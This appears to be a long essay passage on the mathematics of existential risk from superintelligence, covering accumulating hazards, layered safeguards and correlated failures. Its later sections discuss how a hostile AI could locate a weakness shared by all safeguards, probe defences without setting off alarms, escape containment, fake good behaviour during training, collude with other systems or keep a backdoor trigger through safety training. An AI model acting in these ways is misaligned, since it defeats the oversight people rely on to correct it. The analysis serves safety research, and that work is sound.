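Even if the hazard is constant and failure is eventually certain, the size of the hazard greatly affects how long humanity can expect to survive. The philosopher David Thorstad gives a formula for this in *High risk, low reward*. If the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, is a constant r per century, humanity will survive another (1 − r)/r centuries on average. That is four centuries if r is 20 percent, 49 if it is 2 percent and 999 if it is 0.1 percent. A safeguard that permanently cut the risk from 20 percent to 2 percent would add 45 centuries to the average, although the chance of surviving for ever would still be zero.

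A safeguard that works only once is worth much less. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving the risk in every later century unchanged, gains only f times the value of one century. Halving the risk therefore gains half the value of one century, whether the risk starts at 20 percent or 2 percent. Halving a higher risk does more to improve the chance of surviving this century, but the survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

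Even without a superintelligence, asteroids or volcanoes would eventually kill everyone if their hazard stayed constant and people never learned to protect themselves. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) warns against ignoring this background risk when calculating the value of reducing any single danger. Someone who rejects superintelligence because it must eventually fail therefore has to explain why it would fail sooner than everything else, and that depends on how large the hazard is.

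### The condition that decides the matter

The hazard can change over time. If no single hazard is 100 percent, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum of all the hazards, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …, is finite.

1. For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most e^(−h), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying over all the periods shows that S(n) is at most e raised to the power of minus the sum of the hazards up to n. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival tends to zero.
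2. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. If the sum of all the hazards is finite, there must be some period after which the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. From then on, people have a better than even chance of surviving for ever.
3. People also have to reach that period. This takes a finite number of steps, each with a chance above zero, so the chance of reaching it is above zero. Multiplying the two chances gives the chance of surviving for ever, which is therefore above zero too.

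Endless small risks add up to certain failure if they stay the same size or shrink too slowly. If they shrink fast enough, their sum is finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, and failure is not certain.

Four examples, each with a hazard of exactly 1 percent in the first period, show how different the results can be.

| Hazard | Survival after 100 periods | After a million periods | For ever |
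|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent in every period | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1 percent, then half as much each period | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 percent divided by the number of the period | 95% | 87% | 0 |
| 90 percent belief in no hazard, 10 percent belief in a hazard of 10 percent a period | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves each period, the risks add up to 2 percent, so people have about a 98 percent chance of surviving forever.

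If the hazard in each period is 1 percent divided by the period's number, the hazards are 1 percent, ½ percent, ⅓ percent and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so failure is eventually certain, but it grows extremely slowly. The chance of survival is still about 87 percent after a million periods and falls to one half only after about 7 × 10²⁹. If a period is a year, that is more than 10¹⁹ times the present age of the universe. Although failure is eventually certain, as it is with a constant hazard, this case is for any practical purpose much closer to the hazard that halves.

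Even when the hazards have a finite sum, the chance of surviving them all can be low. Hazards of 50 percent, 25 percent, 12.5 percent and so on add up to 100 percent, and people facing them would have only a 29 percent chance of surviving. Whether the sum is finite determines whether surviving forever is possible, but finding out whether it is likely requires adding up the hazards.

### When the risk is doubt about one fact

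The last row of the table represents uncertainty about whether a system is safe. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a superintelligence has stable, harmless goals and will never cause an irreversible failure. If they are wrong, it has a 10 percent chance of causing one each year. The chance of surviving the first year is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 99 percent, the same as with a constant 1 percent hazard. After a century, however, it is

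0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^100,

which is about 90 percent instead of 37. Nearly all of the danger comes from the original 10 percent doubt.

Each year without a failure is also evidence that the engineers were right. After ten such years, their doubt should have fallen from 10 percent to about 3.7 percent, and the hazard for the next year from 1 percent to about 0.37 percent. After 50 years the hazard is less than 0.01 percent. The hazard falls even though nobody has improved the machine, because if the engineers were wrong, it would probably have failed by then.

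That reassurance depends on how a dangerous system would behave. If it would wait until it was strong enough to win, ten quiet years would be about as likely with a dangerous system as with a safe one, so the engineers would learn very little from them. The total risk could still be 10 percent, but most of it would come late.

### A billion self-modifications

In an online discussion of whether developers could rely on imperfect safety methods, Yudkowsky applied the accumulation argument to machines that rewrite themselves. He denied asking for perfect safety. He was concerned about any design in which each self-modification has its own chance of corrupting the system's goals, even if all the earlier ones went well. Over a billion modifications, he argued, that chance adds up to nearly 100 percent. He thought designers might avoid this by using exact methods such as proofs, because a program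 on a computer chip runs in a very predictable environment.

The claim is too strong as stated, because a billion modifications is a finite number. If each modification carries a constant one-in-a-billion risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a billion modifications is about 63 percent. At one in ten billion it is about 10 percent, and at one in a trillion it is 0.1 percent. So the risk would not have to fall over time if it were small enough from the start. But it would have to be extraordinarily small, and Yudkowsky is right that a developer who aimed for 99 percent reliability at each step would fall far short.

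One participant objected that a fault in the first version need not last for a billion modifications, because the fourth or tenth version might repair it. Another replied that this will not work if the fault lies in the part of the program that judges modifications, because a system that mistakes faults for improvements will add more of them. Either outcome is possible, and which is more likely depends on whether anything outside the system, such as a person or an unchanged copy of an earlier version, checks its changes.

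A further objection was that the modifications share a design, so one flaw could corrupt many of them and their failures can't be independent. If a flaw would corrupt half of all changes, the chance of ten clean ones in a row is less than one in a thousand, so ten clean changes are good evidence against such a flaw, by the same reasoning as with the engineers' doubt. But ten clean changes are almost no evidence against a flaw that corrupts one change in a billion, and a flaw that rare still matters over a billion changes.

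In a related discussion, someone pointed out that successive risks could shrink. If they were 1 percent, 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on, the total would be less than 2 percent. A sceptic asked what would make them fall so fast, and doubted that a self-modifying system would get enough outside help in the time available.

A graduate student in machine learning offered a more general way to keep the total risk down. Suppose a system has a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means irreversible failure, and each modification, on average, leaves the score at least as high as it was. Mathematicians call this process a submartingale. The chance that the score never reaches 0 is then at least as high as the starting score. This is because the average score stays at or above the starting score, and since no score exceeds 1, the average can't be higher than the chance that the score is above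 0. A system that starts at 0.98 therefore has at least a 98 percent chance of surviving any number of modifications, even if each carries some risk.

The rule implies that any risk of failure must be offset by a higher score when the system does not fail. If a system with a score of 0.90 takes a 1 percent risk of failure, its score has to rise to about 0.909 on average when it does not fail. Since the score can't rise above 1, the room for such increases eventually runs out, and the risks have to shrink. Another participant complained that this redescribes the problem without solving it. The student partly agreed, but thought it suggests a practical rule of accepting a risk only if it should bring enough new knowledge to reduce later risks by as much. Yudkowsky did not see where the underlying guarantee would come from, because the results of statistical tests in one setting may not hold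 in another. His objection seems right for now, since nobody has defined such a score for a real system.

Programs that modify themselves already exist in a limited form. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that edit their own code, producing a branching tree of versions. Earlier methods choose which branches to extend by their scores on software engineering tests, assuming that a version that scores well will also have better descendants. These tests do not detect a change in goals unless it affects the programming, so selecting by these scores gives no reason to expect the hazard per modification to fall.

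### One gamble or many

Another online exchange concerned whether people face the danger from a powerful AI once or repeatedly. One participant offered a deliberately simple model in which an AI's influence over humanity, I, grows according to

dI/dt = γI,

where γ measures how misaligned the AI is. If alignment is perfect, γ is zero and its influence never grows. If γ is even slightly above zero, the influence grows exponentially until it overwhelms people. In this model, anything less than perfect alignment ends in the same way.

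The model leaves out how long a takeover would take and whether anybody resists. If an AI starts with a thousandth of the influence it needs to take over, a takeover would take about 690 years when γ is 1 percent a year, and about 69,000 years when γ is 0.01 percent. If people or other systems can reduce its influence by more than γ each year, its influence shrinks. The model's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that nobody can correct a small error while it is still small, which is the main point in dispute.

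Another participant accepted that an AI's influence would probably not stay small, but thought the risk comes only once. An AI with great influence might kill everyone. If it does not, people can expect to live long and well, because an agent has reason to keep its goals stable, whatever they are, so its motives would not change at random from day to day.

The first participant replied that the risk could still recur in several ways. The AI might make a mistake when upgrading itself or designing a successor, although probably a less obvious one than people would make. It might behave well until a very unusual situation made it behave badly from then on. It might choose its actions partly at random, with a tiny probability of choosing each terrible one. Even if its goals were permanently fixed when it was built, people might not see the result immediately.

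These possibilities don't all lead to the same long-run outcome. Random choice is the easiest to deal with, because designers can make a program always take its highest-rated option or discard every option rated below some level. Unusual situations remain dangerous as long as the world keeps producing new kinds of them, but each one the system handles safely leaves one fewer to worry about. The outcome of a delayed result is settled at the start and only becomes visible later, so the risk doesn't accumulate. Successors are the most serious difficulty, because a more capable system can fail in ways its predecessor could not.

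### What could make the hazard fall

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes "state risks", which last as long as people remain in some condition, from "transition risks", which they face once, when they move from one condition to another. Keeping a hostile superintelligence confined is a state risk, because it might escape on any day. Switching on a new system whose goals may be wrong is mostly a transition risk. The essay recommends reducing state risks as early as possible, because they accumulate, and suggests that people might put off a transition indefinitely if it would not reduce any state risk.

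The risks from transitions also accumulate if there are enough transitions. If companies build a new generation every year and each carries a 1 percent risk, the result is the same as a constant hazard of 1 percent a year. If they stop after 20 generations, the chance of surviving all 20 is about 82 percent. A permanent limit on capability would therefore cap the total risk from transitions, though people would then face a state risk that somebody breaks the limit.

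The transitions could also become safer. Suppose each generation helps people check the next one so well that the hazard falls by a tenth each time. Starting from 1 percent, the hazards add up to 10 percent, and the chance of surviving an unlimited number of generations is about 90 percent. If the hazard instead stopped falling at 0.1 percent, failure would again be certain eventually, after about a thousand more generations on average. So the improvement has to continue, and it has to exceed whatever danger each new generation's greater capability adds.

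A stable, aligned superintelligence might lower its own risk of failure by repairing itself. Suppose each copy of its goals has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption each year, and the system replaces any damaged copy from a sound one at the end of the year. If it keeps one copy in the first year and adds another every year, the chance of losing every copy is 1 percent in the first year, 0.01 percent in the second and 0.0001 percent in the third. The chance that it ever loses them all is only about 1.01 percent. This calculation assumes that no single cause can corrupt all the copies together and that the repair program works.

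The hazard may well be rising in the near term, as Christiano's estimates imply. It can rise for a decade and still have a finite sum if it falls fast enough afterwards, but people do not get back what they lose during the rise.

### The time of perils

Philosophers and economists have debated a similar question about humanity. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to manage it. If it survives, it becomes much safer. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view, and put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

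A risk of one in six per century could not continue for long. Humanity's chance of surviving ten such centuries is about 16 percent, and its chance of surviving a hundred is roughly one in 80 million. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad calculates that even a one in 100 million chance of surviving another billion years, the scale of future that some writers imagine, requires an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century. He adds that people alive today can do something about the risk in nearby centuries but very little about it in distant ones, so later generations would have to keep it low themselves.

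In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models the time of perils as a number of centuries with a high risk of extinction, followed by a permanently much lower risk. He finds that reducing today's risk has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and 0.1 percent afterwards. Reducing this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 is worth about 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts 50, because humanity would then almost certainly die out before the period ended anyway.

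He illustrates this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, the person should do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts a year, they have almost no chance of surviving and would do better to enjoy the days they have left. The all-or-nothing argument fits the year-long danger, while people who think superintelligence will be dangerous for a few years and safe afterwards have something like the weekend in mind.

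However, humanity could survive forever only if the risk kept falling. If it dropped once and then stayed at 0.1 percent per century, humanity would still die out eventually, after about a thousand more centuries on average.

In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) give an economic reason why risk might fall over time. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The risk first rises with new technology and then falls as people spend more on protection. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that some economists propose for pollution. They argue that faster growth usually lowers the total risk, even if it raises the risk at first, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology.

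An earlier version of the model by Aschenbrenner alone takes the hazard at time t to be

δ_t = δ̄ C_t^ε H_t^(−β),

where C is the amount people consume, H is the amount of safety they produce, and δ̄, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1 and people double both consumption and safety, the hazard stays the same. If safety grows 2 percent a year faster than consumption, the hazard shrinks by about 2 percent a year. A hazard that starts at 0.1 percent a year would then add up to only about 5 percent over all time. But if consumption increases the risk much more strongly than safety reduces it, and safety research yields less and less, Aschenbrenner finds that it may be impossible to avoid an eventual catastrophe.

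The conclusion therefore depends on ε and β, and *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that there is little evidence about either. A participant in the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the same forum thinks the conclusion depends mostly on two assumptions, that safety research reduces the risk exponentially and that it does so fast. The model shows that the hazards could have a finite sum, but without evidence for these assumptions it gives little reason to think they will.

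Thorstad also argues that advancing technology, not rising consumption, makes rogue AI and engineered diseases more dangerous. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. He also objects that the model assumes societies spend the best possible amount on safety, whereas each country prefers to leave the cost to the others. These objections apply strongly to AI, where the companies that gain from a more capable system bear only a small part of the risk.

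A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* questioned how its model treats a halt in growth. In the model, if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard would stay at its existing level and the risk would keep accumulating. The commenter expected the hazard to fall nearly to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. If the danger is a state risk, which comes from living with powerful AI, it is better to move quickly to something safer, but if it is a transition risk, which comes from each new system, a halt prevents it.

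Thorstad leaves aside Bostrom's suggestion that AI itself might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single agent able to manage every other risk. An aligned superintelligence might then reduce the risk from wars and diseases as well as from itself. But people would be relying on a single system, and they could lose everything if it failed irreversibly.

### Snow's certainty

In 1960, the British novelist and physicist C.P. Snow told American scientists that if the nuclear arms race continued and spread to more countries, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty because, with enough weapons in enough hands, accident or madness would set one off. The arms race continued, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

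Snow used the same reasoning as the all-or-nothing argument, but gave a date. A constant risk would have to be about 37 percent a year to produce a 99 percent chance of nuclear use within ten years. At that rate, the chance of no nuclear use in the 66 years since would be less than one in ten trillion. Even with a 50 percent chance of use per decade, the chance of 66 years without it would be only about 1 percent. So Snow greatly overestimated the risk, or governments reduced it, for example with the partial test ban of 1963 and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

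The record does not show that the risk is negligible. If the risk were a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of going 66 years without nuclear use would be about half, and nuclear use would still be more likely than not over the next 70 years. The record also does not show that the risk is constant, since two countries with more experience and better communications may be less likely to start a war by mistake than they were in 1960.

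A clean record would be even weaker evidence about the risk of an irreversible AI failure. If a country had used one nuclear bomb in 1975, most people would have survived to record it, so the years without nuclear use are some evidence of how large the risk was. An AI failure might kill everyone, leaving nobody to record it. Anyone able to look back would therefore find no such failure, whether the risk had been small or they had been lucky.

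## Whether many imperfect safeguards make a reliable one

People could live alongside a superintelligence for a long time if the yearly risk of harm were small enough. No single safeguard looks likely to make it that small, so AI developers plan to use several at once. This approach is called defence in depth, and harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. If three independent safeguards each fail one year in ten, all three fail in the same year only one time in a thousand. The chance of a century without a breach is then about 90 percent, compared with about 0.003 percent for one such safeguard alone.

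Anyone who thinks uncertain control is worthless has to explain why this multiplication doesn't apply. The usual explanation is that safeguards against a superintelligence would not fail independently.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could misfire. The mathematician John von Neumann lectured in 1952 on how reliable a machine made of such parts could be. The lectures appeared in print in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

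Suppose engineers give the same data to three copies of a machine and accept the answer that at least two of them produce. Each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the part that counts the votes is wrong with probability ε. The chance of a wrong result is then

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the vote counter is perfect and each of the three copies is wrong 10 percent of the time, the result is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. A stack of three safeguards with the same error rate fails only one time in a thousand, because all three have to fail, whereas a vote goes wrong when two copies do. The parts also have to be fairly good, because if ε is one in six or more, repeated voting makes the result no better than a coin toss.

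A machine that votes in this way can't be more reliable than its last vote counter. Von Neumann removed this limit by sending each signal along a bundle of many lines. If at least 93 percent of the lines carry a pulse, the signal is a "yes", and if at most 7 percent do, it is a "no". No single part can then spoil the result. With parts that err 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines fails about 3 percent of the time, but a bundle of 10,000 fails only two or three times in ten billion. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need 14,000 lines in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. With 25 percent more lines, it would be about 1,600 times as reliable. He thought the method impractical with the technology of the time. It also fails for any size of bundle if the parts err more than about 1.07 percent of the time.

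Von Neumann's result weakens the claim by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne that safeguards can only be as reliable as the fallible people and devices they depend on. But it assumes that each part fails independently and at a constant rate, and von Neumann called the constant rate unrealistic. He also had to shuffle the lines between stages, because errors could otherwise reinforce one another.

### Voting among AI agents

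In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a similar method for AI, which he called reliability amplification. He hoped to build a strong AI system by combining many weaker agents, but combining them carelessly makes the whole less reliable. If ten agents each have a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and one bad contribution is enough to spoil the result, the system fails nearly 10 percent of the time. Reliability amplification is meant to bring that error rate back down.

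Christiano's method uses three agents, each with a small probability ε of being hostile. They discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If two of the agents are hostile, the method fails, but that happens only about 3ε² of the time. If one is hostile, the outcome depends on whether the other two can recognise a good proposal. If ε is 1 percent and the good agents always recognise each other's proposals, the failure rate is about 0.03 percent. If they can only guess, it is about 1 percent, the same as for a single agent.

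Copies that work correctly will agree on the one right answer to an ordinary calculation, but a decision may have many good answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent choosing among them at random. If agents with good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, voting cannot reduce the error rate below 1 percent. Decisions that depend on one another are harder still, because the agents need a common plan. Without one, the first vote commits them all to the winning agent's plan.

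The agents also need to be about equally capable. If two friendly humans and one hostile superintelligence debate what to do, the superintelligence will probably get its way even though it is outnumbered. Christiano accepts that his method fails against an adversary that powerful.

A reader pointed out that voting makes errors more likely on questions that the agents usually get wrong. If each agent has a 60 percent chance of failing on some question, a majority of three fails about 65 percent of the time. This is a serious problem for copies of a single trained network, since the copies will probably fail on the same questions.

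### Failures with a common cause

In engineering, a common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy, and that the nuclear industry has led the work on them since the 1970s. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature and poor maintenance among the typical causes. It also describes a simple way to estimate the effect of common-cause failures, using a number β for the share of each component's failures that come from a shared cause.

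Suppose again that each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, but that a tenth of those failures come from a cause that defeats all the safeguards together. The shared cause then strikes 1 percent of the time. The remaining failures, about 9 percent for each safeguard, are independent. The chance that three safeguards all fail is roughly

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107,

or about 1.1 percent, more than ten times the figure for fully independent safeguards.

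| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

Adding layers after the third hardly helps, because they don't address the shared cause of failure. Halving the chance of that shared cause would reduce the joint failure rate of three safeguards from 1.1 percent to about 0.6 percent, while adding any number of layers could only reduce it to 1 percent. If these rates are yearly, the shared cause reduces the chance of a century without a breach from 90 percent to 34 percent.

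America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports that when a nuclear plant has a deficiency, the increased chance of a common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the added risk. The NRC and the Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of such failures at American plants, so engineers can estimate the risk from experience. Nobody has a comparable record for safeguards on a superintelligence, so any value of β for them is a guess.

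### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Physical parts wear out at different times, but identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes. Software engineers therefore proposed N-version programming in 1978. Separate programmers write N versions of a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The method assumes that programmers who work apart make different mistakes.

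Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had run on several million cases.

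Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave a correct result more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Each shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so none came from a single teacher. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Testing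 may also catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

Redundancy would still have improved reliability in the experiment. A single version failed about 700 times in a million on average. The published counts imply that a vote among three versions chosen at random would have failed about 37 times in a million, counting the vote as wrong whenever at least two of them failed. Voting would therefore have made the program about 19 times as reliable, far less than the improvement of more than 600 times that independent failures would have given.

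Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend beyond this application, and that it was not a reason to reject the method altogether. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high. Joint failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough trials to observe them. People would want to rely on multiplying small probabilities in these same cases.

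Interest in the method has recently revived because language models can write programs cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Because they all come from the same training, versions written by one language model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

### Seven alignment techniques

Major AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, cite defence in depth as part of their approach to safety. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a 2025 preprint published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn ask whether the available techniques would fail under the same conditions. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures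 are independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, the ten techniques together are less reliable than a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time.

Dung and Mai examine seven techniques.

- Human feedback: people rate a system's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following written principles.
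- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system, which may learn to do better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.
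- Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers, then trains a new AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

They then consider seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. One of these is emergent misalignment. Researchers found that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas.

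| Failure mode | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Systems start faking good behaviour early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
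| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Training for good behaviour carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

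For three cases in the last column, the paper's text is inconsistent with its summary: Scientist AI under sudden jumps, iterated amplification under faking, and iterated amplification under collusion.

The techniques that cost least have the most failure conditions in common. Five of the conditions could defeat human feedback, and all five could also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. Adding the other two techniques to human feedback may still help, since a condition that can defeat a technique will not always do so. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on such techniques carries a high risk, and that developers should proceed more cautiously if the failures of all available techniques are strongly correlated.

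They also conclude that a technique that fails under unusual conditions can be a better subject for research than one that fails less often. If an existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first also fails, reduces the joint failure rate to 5 percent. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the first, reduces it to 3 percent.

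For this reason Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining debate with representation engineering. At least one of the two should still work under most of the conditions. The clear exception is dangerous generalisation, which threatens six of the seven techniques and which they consider one of the most urgent problems to study. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share few weaknesses with the cheap techniques, but private companies will probably avoid these two because of their cost. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case a problem such as resistance to being shut down becomes serious.

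The study is a conceptual analysis. Dung and Mai reasoned about each combination of technique and condition, and they call the result exploratory and uncertain. They did not estimate how likely each condition is, or how often two techniques would fail together under it. Some of the techniques may be hard to combine because they assume different ways of training a system. The study also leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that work on a system whose alignment is imperfect. Dung and Mai consider these promising as additional layers because they differ so much from training methods.

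However, there is some direct evidence that safeguards can fail together. In an experiment the paper cites, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and three standard training methods used together did not remove the trigger.

### An adversary that looks for the shared weakness

Unlike vibration in an aircraft, a hostile superintelligence could search for a weakness that all its safeguards share. A commenter on a news report about Dung and Mai's study objected that correlations measured in ordinary use mean little, because an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen together.

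Knight and Leveson's programs show how much worse a system can perform against an adversary than on random inputs. Suppose engineers had built a voting system from three of the eight versions that failed together. It would have worked on more than 99 percent of random inputs, but an adversary that knew one of the two inputs on which all eight failed could have defeated it every time. Against such an adversary, reliability depends on whether any input defeats every layer and whether the adversary can find it, and hardly at all on the average correlation between failures.

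The AI researcher Beren Millidge defends stacking safeguards. He compares it to ordinary engineering, where nobody tries to build an indestructible bridge, and to computer security, where people face intelligent opponents but rarely prove that a whole system is secure. Developers could combine attempts to give an AI good goals with containment and limits on its computing power. Millidge concedes that a sufficiently powerful hostile AI might break all of these at once, making their failures almost perfectly correlated. But he argues that the AI would not know exactly which defences it faced and, if people were careful, could not find out without setting off alarms. Limits on its computing power would also leave it less able to attack the other defences.

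His argument depends on how much the system can learn from each attempt. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries, because he can solve the dials one at a time. Similarly, safeguards multiply an adversary's difficulties only if it must defeat them all at once and can't tell which ones it has already beaten.

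Because the system needs only one success, the outcome also depends on whether people notice its failed attempts and stop it. Millidge therefore has to assume that the defences stay secret and that people detect and act on most probing. His critics have to assume that all the layers share a weakness, and that the system can either work it out in advance or search for it unnoticed. They don't have to assume many attempts, since a system that understood the defences well enough might make only one.

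Secrecy seems a weak basis for controlling a superintelligence, because researchers publish many of their safety methods and AI models learn from published text. Cryptographers have long designed codes on the assumption that the enemy knows everything except the key. Developers could similarly keep small details secret, such as the timing of inspections, and change them often. That would make the system less certain of evading control, but it would help only if the system cared about the risk of being caught. It also would not remove a flaw that makes the inspections fail whenever they take place.

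Some safeguards shape a system's goals, and others contain the system. Containment matters mainly when the system's goals are already bad. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a superintelligence is hostile, and that a containment system has failed in 1 percent of tests. Multiplying the two gives a 0.1 percent chance of a hostile escape. But if the tests used systems that were not trying to escape, the 1 percent failure rate doesn't apply to a hostile one. If a hostile superintelligence would escape 90 percent of the time, the chance is 9 percent, and containment has removed only a tenth of the danger. The same containment might hold a hostile system of roughly human ability 99 percent of the time. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore most reliable for systems that are not much more capable than the people and machines guarding them.

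## Whether a small flaw in a machine's goals costs little or everything

A superintelligence with the right goals would not need to be contained, so some researchers want developers to work mainly on its goals. But developers can get goals slightly wrong, just as they can contain a machine imperfectly. The question is then whether a slight error would do little harm or as much as a complete failure.

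### Care in place of control

Hinton has argued that developers should build something like "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it really cares about people even when it is more intelligent than they are. A baby can't outwit or overpower its mother, but it is safe with her because she wants to look after it. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", made a similar case at the Las Vegas conference in August 2026 where Hinton spoke. Egan quotes Goertzel as saying that the AI agents that had recently broken out of their test environments were "amoral" rather than evil, because they were just trying to complete their goals. Goertzel wants developers to instil morals in such systems.

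Hinton's proposal that AI care for us as a mother cares for her baby gives up control in the strict sense, since babies don't direct their mothers and a loving parent overrules a child many times a day. Hinton also admits that somebody still has to figure out how to make AI benevolent.

No mother is perfect, and most children grow up anyway, which makes the proposal to give a superintelligence a mother's care seem workable even if that care is flawed. Whether an imperfectly caring superintelligence would be as safe as an imperfect mother depends on the kind of flaw.

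### "Partial alignment"

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with nearly good goals would probably lead to disaster. Readers often take this as an all-or-nothing argument, but the two reject that label in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that alignment doesn't have to be perfect to produce excellent long-term results, and that designers who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI that tolerates some error.

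They claim that "partial alignment" is still likely to be catastrophic, for two main reasons. The first is that good behaviour is a poor measure of good goals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* denies that alignment is a single scale on which an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice. A shop assistant may be polite to every customer because he likes people or because the manager is watching, and customers can't tell which until the manager leaves.

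The other reason is that there is no second try. Researchers can learn a lot from weak AIs, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect many critical differences between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough that a failure could not be undone. They think dealing with all the differences in advance would be very hard even in a mature science, and they compare today's field to alchemy because developers grow AIs without understanding them. Slow progress would give researchers more practice, but none of it would be with a system able to take over.

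Yampolskiy's argument would apply even to the best engineers, because it concerns any risk that never falls to zero. Yudkowsky and Soares focus mostly on one transition and how little today's developers understand, so better science could in principle address their concerns.

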